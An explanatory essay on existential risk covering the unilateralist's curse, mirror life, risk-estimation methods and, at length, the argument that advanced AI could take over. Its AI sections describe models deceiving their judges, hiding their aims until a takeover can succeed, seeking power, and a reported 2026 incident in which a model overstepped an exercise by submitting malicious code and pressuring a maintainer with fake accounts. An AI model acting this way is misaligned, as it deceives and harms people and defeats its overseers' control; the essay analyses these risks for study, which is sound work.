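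Well-meaning people can cause a disaster even when they are not rivals. If each member of a group can take a harmful action alone, the action becomes more likely as the group grows, because only one member has to misjudge it. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, publishing the method would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty laboratories, it is about 92%. In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear weapons, a physicist who sincerely thought the ban on research was misguided might likewise publish the secret.

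The laboratories can avoid the curse by agreeing that none will publish unless most of them are in favor. At least six of the ten would then have to make the same mistake, and the probability of that is about three in a million. The improvement would be smaller if the laboratories shared false assumptions, and a single laboratory could undo it by ignoring the agreement.

### Whether richer societies become safer

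Trammell and Aschenbrenner give economic reasons to expect that societies will supply more safety as they grow richer. This attacks the third premise, although it concerns what a whole society would pay for, not what individual developers would do. Their model uses the hazard rate, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. If X is the sum of the hazard over the whole future, the probability that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is

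exp(−X)

where exp is the exponential function. If the hazard rate started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, X would be about 0.14 and the chance of survival 87%.

If technology goes through the same stages twice as fast, the hazard rate halves every fifty years. X then falls to 0.07 and the chance of survival rises to 93%, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. Stopping all progress at a stage with any lasting risk would make an eventual catastrophe certain.

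All this assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could, even if every new technology is dangerous. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption society gives up for safety. A poor society needs most of its consumption and gives up little, so the hazard rate rises as dangerous technologies arrive. In a rich society, further consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", which resembles a pattern economists have described for pollution.

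The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-term survival only if safety measures are effective enough to outweigh the new dangers without reducing consumption, and if an extra dollar loses more than half its value to people each time their consumption doubles. The second condition fits common estimates in economics.

In their illustration, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival is roughly 65%, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the figures partly for clarity, so the 65% is not a forecast. But the illustration has about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe even in a world that regulates technology as well as the planner can, so someone could accept the whole model and still think technological development very dangerous.

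The model is a better argument against slowing all technology than against guiding it. Regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces the risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress. They also assume that policy is optimal, which conflicts with much of the third premise. Unlike a single planner, a country racing against rivals may not spend its new wealth on safety. Faster progress also may not help if the danger comes from trying new technologies, as with Bostrom's urn, rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, inventing faster does not change the odds of surviving a given number of inventions.

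### First failures and permanent damage

Engineers have made aircraft, dams and bridges safer by studying the ones that failed. Regulators have often learned the same way, as with American dam rules after the Teton collapse. Some people therefore expect small accidents to prompt regulation before a large one happens. This is an objection to the fourth premise, and it is convincing for technologies that fail often, on a small scale, and for the same reasons that would cause a disaster. For example, a leak that infects two laboratory workers with a mild virus can expose a faulty procedure before anyone uses it with a deadly virus.

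The reply that people can learn from early accidents is weaker when the first accident can be as bad as any later one. Physicists could correct their mistake about lithium after Castle Bravo, but if they had wrongly concluded before Trinity that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct them. A small leak of a contagious pathogen can also cause a large accident, since one infected technician may infect nobody or start a pandemic. Regulators who wait for a warning may therefore not get one in time.

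The fifth premise, irreversibility, is true of existential catastrophes by definition, but it matters for disasters that people might survive. Bostrom points out that if nuclear weapons were easy to make and caused a disaster, the survivors would remember how to make them, or rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics. They might also have learned to control the danger better. Irreversibility is easier to defend for disasters caused by living things that spread and evolve in the wild.

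### Mirror life

All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" molecules and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue against creating one in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Some of the 38 scientists who signed the article had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Adamala had worked toward mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

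"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argues that immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules and might barely respond to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could grow in the wild. The paper does not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

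The case fits the five premises closely. Mirror molecules resist breakdown, which makes them promising as long-lasting drugs, but the same resistance could make a mirror bacterium hard to kill. Scientists could make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could remove it on purpose. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

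In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin objects that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. He expects these bacteria to be far less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. Adamala and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Researchers can investigate the disagreement with mirror molecules alone, which is a good reason to do so before anyone builds a mirror organism.

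The warning has had an effect. A team writing in Think Global Health knows of no remaining research that aims to create mirror bacteria. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. Most experts expect that to take at least a decade. Compared with earlier calls for moratoriums, such as the one on human gene editing, Evans (2025) finds the warning unusually unequivocal for something that was still impossible.

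Mirror life therefore counts against the claims that developers never hold back and that people act only after an accident. But it was an unusually easy technology to give up. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful.

Agreement is harder to reach when the same work is both useful and dangerous. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring mirror organisms closer. People disagree even about banning attempts to create the organisms. At a workshop described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, 27% of participants supported such a ban, 31% opposed it and 42% were unsure, although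 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

### Differential technological development

Scientists who study mirror molecules but refuse to build mirror organisms are practicing differential technological development. Bostrom describes this as slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Work on detection is another example. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, years before anyone could make it.

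The principle can help even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of inventions matters. Suppose a method for making a deadly pathogen will arrive in 2040 and a reliable defense in 2050, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 10%. If governments delay the method by five years and bring the defense forward by three, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that, for pandemics, supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce existential risk more than changing the speed of all research.

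Bostrom recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks and advises researchers not to work on biological weapons or on laser methods that would make it cheaper to enrich uranium. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

Such choices are difficult because many discoveries help both attackers and defenders. A cheaper way to produce vaccines might also make pathogens cheaper to produce, and a poorly designed rule against the pathogens could delay the vaccines. Careful laboratories are also more likely to obey the rule than reckless ones. These are reasons to target restrictions narrowly and to prefer technologies that are clearly protective. Bostrom accepts that the approach is not enough on its own when a defense is much harder to develop than the weapon. Delaying the weapon would then only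 postpone the need for some way to stop anyone from using it.

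## The argument about advanced AI built without specific safety work

Advanced AI fits the general argument about technology, but it also poses a danger that a virus or a bomb does not, because an AI system can make plans. If a system is more capable than people and its goals differ from the ones its developers intended, it may work against them. The best-known argument that this would happen by default starts from the claim that training rewards behavior that looks good to the people judging it, so a system can end up with goals that nobody intended. The argument continues that power helps with most goals, so the system has a reason to seek it, and that a capable system can hide its aims until people are unable to stop it. People may then lose control permanently.

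### What the argument assumes

In 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, told the story of an imaginary company, Magma, that trains an AI model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma gives Alex a wide variety of tasks, and people score the results. Training then adjusts Alex so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Cotra argues that AI systems would more likely than not take over the world if three assumptions held:

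- Racing forward: companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- Scaling: this way of training, with larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

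Cotra finds the scaling assumption plausible. She includes the other two to show how large the danger would be without countermeasures, and does not claim they are true.

The leading developers now do more than the third assumption allows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of the company's models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment (a tendency to act against the developers' intentions) is very unlikely to pervade them unnoticed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR, an outside group that evaluates AI, assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. "No specific safety work" is therefore a counterfactual, so a risk estimate that assumes it shows how much depends on safety work but does not predict the actual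 risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach a stronger conclusion than Cotra in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which both helped write, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Those methods include today's safety work, so the argument applies even to careful developers. Someone can accept Cotra's argument and still reject this one, for instance by thinking that developers can find adequate countermeasures in time.

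Both versions of the argument assume that AI will become much more capable than people. MIRI argues that human ability is not a natural limit. Programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

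Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the argument needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence, by which each generation of models has been smarter than the last. Nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just below human level. Alexander points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics is a favorable example because it requires no experiments. Pinker's point is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine, but not a good reason to expect AI to stop at the level of the best doctors.

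### Training rewards what looks good

Human judges make mistakes, and training rewards a model for exploiting them. Suppose Alex cannot complete a task. The judges score an honest admission of failure 0.3. They score a false report of success 1 if they believe it and 0 if they catch it. If they catch 60% of false reports, lying scores 0.4 on average, so training favors it. Magma can lower the score for a caught lie to −1, which brings the average for lying down to −0.2, so honesty scores higher. But if Alex can predict which lies the judges will catch, it scores best by telling only the lies they will miss, which the heavier penalty does not affect.

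Alex does whatever scores best, which usually means being helpful and appearing safe, but sometimes means deceiving people. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Alex can do this because it understands that it is an AI model, how Magma trains it, and how its judges think, which Cotra calls situational awareness.

Ordinary training nevertheless seems to produce good behavior. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that early chatbots were often offensive and that human feedback made ChatGPT far more polite. Companies cannot easily sell a model that insults customers or deletes their files, so they have a strong reason to keep improving its behavior.

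Cotra agrees that ordinary training can probably solve everyday problems of this kind, but warns that a company could mistake this success for proof that its models are safe. Alex would be polite and careful in the laboratory whether it shared Magma's aims or only wanted a high score. If a well-meaning model passes 99% of safety tests and a scheming one passes 98%, passing a test is almost no evidence of which kind a model is. The objection is more convincing for weak models, which would often fail if they tried to fool their judges, so good behavior is weaker evidence of safety in more capable models.

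### Goals that nobody intended

A model is scored on its behavior, and different goals can produce the same behavior. Alex might learn to help people, to get high scores, or to pursue something else that coincided with high scores during training. Magma would see the same results in all three cases until Alex faced a situation where the goals conflicted. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a companion essay to Cotra's, argues that this could lead to disaster even if developers build and use their systems with good intentions.

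People who make this argument often compare training with evolution, which favored ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. The comparison supports the claim that selection can produce goals other than the one it selects for. It is weaker evidence about AI training, because evolution had no engineer who could inspect the results and change the procedure.

Many people doubt that an AI system can have goals at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky was that an AI would have to be able to want something before it could want to kill everyone. He later reconsidered, partly because many intelligent people disagreed with him and he had thought much less about extinction risk from AI than about climate change, his main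 worry until then. He now regards his old arguments as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He remains too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, still gives the skeptical answer, "nothing much".

The usual reply is that the argument only requires an AI to "want" things in the sense of choosing actions that lead to a goal. A chess program has no desire to win, but it chooses moves that lead to checkmate and finds new ones when its opponent blocks them. Nielsen adds that companies have strong incentives to build systems that act this way, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work "better" with more independence.

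This answers the claim that AI cannot pursue goals, but it does not show that a model's goals would be stable. A model whose aims changed within a day would be unreliable, but it would struggle to carry out a long plan against humanity. Much of the disagreement is about whether training produces lasting goals. Companies that want AI to run a research project for months will have to aim for at least some persistence in its goals.

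### Why power would help

A system whose only goal is to cure as many diseases as possible would benefit from more computers, money and laboratories, and it would cure nothing if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the general point that a system which always does what best serves its goal has reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the outcome. Its interests then conflict with those of anyone else who needs the same resources, even if their goals once seemed compatible.

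In Cotra's story, the conflict becomes serious once Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research. The copies change the world so fast that people can no longer follow the details and can only score Alex on whether things seem to be going well. Seizing control of the scoring then serves Alex better than earning high scores, because it could keep its scores high indefinitely. If Alex has some other goal, a takeover would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that goal.

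But many goals don't benefit from unlimited power. A program that books one flight and then stops would gain nothing from controlling an airline. AI Impacts also limits its claim to many possible goals of a system that maximizes something, and a real model may not maximize anything. Developers could build narrow systems, each with a modest task and a short time to do it. Cotra expects real models to be more specialized than those in the story.

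The reply is that people have incentives to build ambitious systems. Magma wants Alex to make creative, long-term plans because a scientist that can do so would be worth far more than a booking program. People have also been willing to give machines dangerous powers. Nielsen's most striking example is Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if the country's leaders were killed. These are good reasons to expect that someone will build ambitious systems, but laws might still prevent it by changing the incentives.

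### Hiding the difference

If Alex tried to seize power early, it would probably fail, because Magma could shut it down or retrain it. If Alex understands this, it will behave well until an attempt is likely to succeed. Alex could therefore pass Magma's tests right up to the takeover.

Developers may get warnings before that point, because weaker models will presumably try to deceive someone and fail long before a model can deceive everyone. Cotra replies that the simplest response to a failed attempt is to give the behavior a very low score, which may teach the model to be more patient. Researchers would then see fewer warning signs while the danger stayed the same or grew.

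That is a convincing reply if the company does nothing more. If it instead responds to the attempt by stopping, studying the model and changing how it trains the next one, even a single failure could be very useful. This step therefore depends heavily on assuming that the safety effort is naive. But serious effort does not remove the problem. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

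### Whether people could regain control

Cotra's story ends with Alex defending its position against any human attempt to regain control, by killing people if necessary. Humanity might also survive under machines it could not remove from power. Either way, people could not learn from the failure and try again, and the loss of control would be an existential catastrophe if the world that followed was bad enough.

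One reason for optimism is that powerful AI may take a long time to gain that much influence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organizations change. A hospital, for example, might need years to test an excellent AI surgeon, insure it and persuade patients to accept it. Such delays would give society time to notice problems and withdraw authority from systems that misused it. The paper calls for institutional reform and describes society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks.

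Some people who take the danger seriously think a slower transition would reduce it. One reader argued in a comment on *The Problem* that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent.

Nielsen replies that institutions can adapt only if capabilities improve slowly enough, and that even experts can miss a sudden change. For example, William Leahy, a US admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also doubts that people could simply turn dangerous systems off. Social media platforms would already be hard to shut down if they proved harmful, because they are embedded in society and powerful interests depend on them.

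A hospital's caution about adopting AI does little to slow an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to start from its customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. The protection institutions provide therefore depends partly on whether AI can become superintelligent through research inside a few companies before most other organizations adopt it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence.

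Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Disasters without a rebellious AI

Nielsen argues that the underlying danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever wields it, machine or person, and that people pay too much attention to whether AI will rebel. This is a version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis in which AI makes the discovery of new technologies much faster, including any that could devastate civilization.

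His main example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Police found that it had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. AI could give the next such group the competence that Aum lacked.

Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection is fragile. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a publicly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents. Armies and intelligence agencies are also unlikely to accept the limits that suit a consumer product. Nielsen thinks the best skeptical response is that society has other defenses, such as police work and controls on the equipment for making DNA. He expects these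 defenses to work well at first but fall behind as AI improves.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also argue that the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it. They use this to question the focus on extinction, whereas Nielsen thinks people with enough power could cause it. The two positions differ mostly on how much power AI will give people.

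Nielsen, who hopes to be "totally wrong", argues controversially that alignment research speeds up AI development by making systems more useful and easier to sell, which attracts money. Human feedback made ChatGPT acceptable to the public, and its success helped start a race toward superintelligence. An aligned system can also be dangerous if its owner wants to harm people. Nielsen is right that alignment is not enough for safety. Whether alignment work does more harm than good is much less clear, because an unreliable system would add a danger and could still be misused. The answer depends on how much the work speeds up development, and one product is weak evidence of that.

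People could also lose influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes several parts of society "each individually moving away from human influence and control". Governments and companies now need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers, so they have practical reasons to look after them. If AI takes over these roles, those reasons weaken, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. Voters could still object, as long as they had the power to enforce their decisions.

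For extinction in particular, Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They write a scenario for each of the five classes:

| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and most people starve. |
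| States | Military drones answer every border violation with a larger attack, until the war is global. |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases deadly pathogens and tries to bargain with its private vaccine. |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity to end rehearse an attack in a simulated world, with AI's help, until they have fixed the flaws in their plan. |
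| AI systems | Two AI systems take over the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the survivors as raw material. |

A scenario that fits more than one class goes in the first that matches. A scenario counts as intentional even if it causes more harm than anyone intended, such as a war that kills almost everyone when each side only meant to kill its enemies.

Critch and Tsimerman define the classes to cover every possible case, so the taxonomy is no evidence that any of them is likely. The scenarios help people who cannot imagine how AI could kill everyone, but each contains many details that would all have to come true. The taxonomy also leaves out falling birth rates and permanent dystopias, so it covers only part of existential risk. It is useful mainly because it shows that no single remedy is enough. For example, a perfectly obedient AI would prevent the last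 scenario but might make the company's attack easier.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic counts nine such cases in the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5.

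According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found that it caused no real-world harm.

The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, so it may only have been mistaken about its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for believing that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

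The incident supports two of the argument's steps. A model with extensive safety training still pursued a task in ways nobody wanted, and it used deception because it was useful. The incident is much weaker evidence for the other steps. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, which does not show a lasting desire for power, and it did not hide well enough to keep AISI's security team from noticing unusual data transfers.

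Such incidents also appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a setup mistake connected them to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. But most of those transcripts gave the models little opportunity to do anything similar, so a rate of four in 481 million would greatly understate the risk when they do have the opportunity. Anthropic's first search had also missed one of the four incidents.

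The other important evidence concerns the overall risk from current models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment, says that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

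Limited capability is a good reason to expect little danger from a particular model, but later models may be more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If later models can do much more, developers will need to show that safeguards or alignment keep the risk low. Jurkovic and colleagues found those parts of Anthropic's case less convincing.

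## Methods of estimation, and what past frequencies can show

The arguments about technology and AI give reasons to expect danger, but they do not produce a probability. Researchers have tried many ways of getting one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the approaches into ten methods. They rated each method on four criteria:

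- Rigor: whether it makes good use of the limited evidence.
- Uncertainty: whether it helps people express how unsure they are and avoid bias.
- Accessibility: whether a small research group could use it.
- Utility: whether the results are credible and help people decide what to do.

| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
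| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (like fault trees, but able to include failures that depend on each other) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
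| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best on every criterion, so Beard, Rowe and Fox advise researchers to choose according to their purpose and resources, though they would like more use of structured expert panels. They are more critical of how people use the methods. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. Researchers also keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist, and often leave out their uncertainty because admitting it could make them look less credible.

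In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replies that the probability of an existential catastrophe cannot be separated from its severity. Most of the studies in the review estimate how likely an event such as nuclear war is, but not how likely it is to do enough damage to count as an existential catastrophe, so they do not give the probability of one.

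Baum also notes that the methods rated as producing the best results are rated the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but think researchers could easily do better on both counts. They are probably right, since writing down one's assumptions and giving a range instead of a single figure takes very little effort. Baum adds that a number is worth the effort only if it could affect a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whether the risk is large or small.

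### Counting and extrapolating

The simplest method is to count past events. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate that an asteroid at least 5 km wide hits the Earth about once every 6 million years. If the rate is constant, the chance of such an impact in the next century is about 1 in 60,000.

Short records are less reliable. If a smaller kind of asteroid has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a hundred years of records contain no impact. A researcher who only counted impacts would then underestimate the risk. Near misses can help, because how often asteroids pass close to the Earth is evidence of how often one will hit it.

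For events that have never happened, researchers sometimes extrapolate from smaller ones. They may assume a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Suppose an attack with a biological weapon kills more than 1,000 people once every ten years. If attacks become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, an attack that kills all 8 billion people happens about once in 20,000 years. If they become ten times rarer, it happens about once in 80 million years. Researchers cannot tell which rate is right from a few small attacks, and the pattern may not hold for very large ones.

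Researchers who use the same simple model can reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### What humanity's survival shows

Counting hazards one by one also misses any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived every natural hazard, known and unknown, for at least 200,000 years. Let m be the probability that natural causes end humanity in any given year, and suppose it is constant. The chance of surviving T years is then

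(1 − m)^T

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, or about one in 1.6 million. That chance is so small that humanity's survival almost rules out a yearly risk that high. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival would be about 10%. That is too large to rule the figure out, but the true risk is probably lower.

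A longer record gives a stricter bound:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Likely upper bound on yearly risk | Almost certain upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

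Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a figure of 1 in 870,000, which comes from the longest record. It relies on also assuming that earlier human species faced much the same risk as people do now.

The 10% in this calculation is the chance of surviving if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000. The chance that the yearly risk is that high also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A person who started out thinking that a risk of 1 in 87,000 was ten times as likely as a negligible one should now consider them about equally likely. To still find a risk of 1 in 14,000 plausible, a person would have to have started with a far stronger belief in it.

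Other evidence fits these bounds. One of the higher estimates for mammals gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in a given year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions fit less easily, because one recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. But communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, so humanity could probably survive most eruptions of this kind.

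Even the almost certain upper bound on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, is only 0.7% per century. If Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century is roughly right, nearly all of that risk must come from human activity.

### Why the bound does not apply to new technology

People 200,000 years ago did not face nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is no evidence about either. The shorter record since nuclear weapons were invented adds little. Humanity has lived with them for 81 years, and a yearly extinction risk of 2.8% would still leave a 10% chance of surviving that long. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, the likely upper bound for nuclear weapons is therefore 2.8% a year, or 94% over a century. This is not a reason to believe the risk is that high, but survival alone cannot rule it out.

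For a technology that does not exist yet, T is zero, and (1 − m)^0 equals 1 for any value of m. Humanity's survival so far is therefore no evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

Some risks are partly natural. Air travel can spread a new disease further, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound is still of some use for such risks. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to believe that modern conditions have made these diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be.

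Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human activity probably poses a greater extinction risk than nature, but concede that the evidence for human-caused risk is much more speculative. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the almost certain upper bound on the risk from natural causes. Because the comparison depends on Kennedy's guess and an assumed chance of extinction, it shows only that fairly modest assumptions are enough to put the human risk above the natural one.

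The bound also applies only to extinction. For most of the past 200,000 years there was no civilization to collapse, so this record cannot show how likely a permanent collapse is.

### The anthropic shadow

An obvious objection to using survival as evidence is that nobody could have observed anything else. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to calculate its extinction rate. *Observer selection effects* gives a broader example. Every living person's ancestors survived at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9% of all species have died out, and it would be a mistake to expect the same luck in the future.

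Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the frequency of natural disasters that could have wiped out their ancestors, because only survivors can study the geological record. In their main example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 200 planets with these odds, about 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 10 of them. People would also survive on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only 10 of the 110 planets with survivors would therefore show signs of one. The survivors would see a rate of 1 in 11, while the true rate is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high.

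This gap is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend placing no confidence in estimates based on history. Evidence from other sources is less affected. For instance, astronomers can look for asteroids directly, regardless of what hit the Earth in the past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bound. They assumed that humans had to develop something, such as language or science, before they could study their past. If this development happens by chance, the bias is small even when the development usually takes far longer than 200,000 years. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, a few might still develop science, but they would have to do so very quickly and would look back on a short history. People who look back on 200,000 years are therefore probably not in such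 a world. In this model, the likely bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

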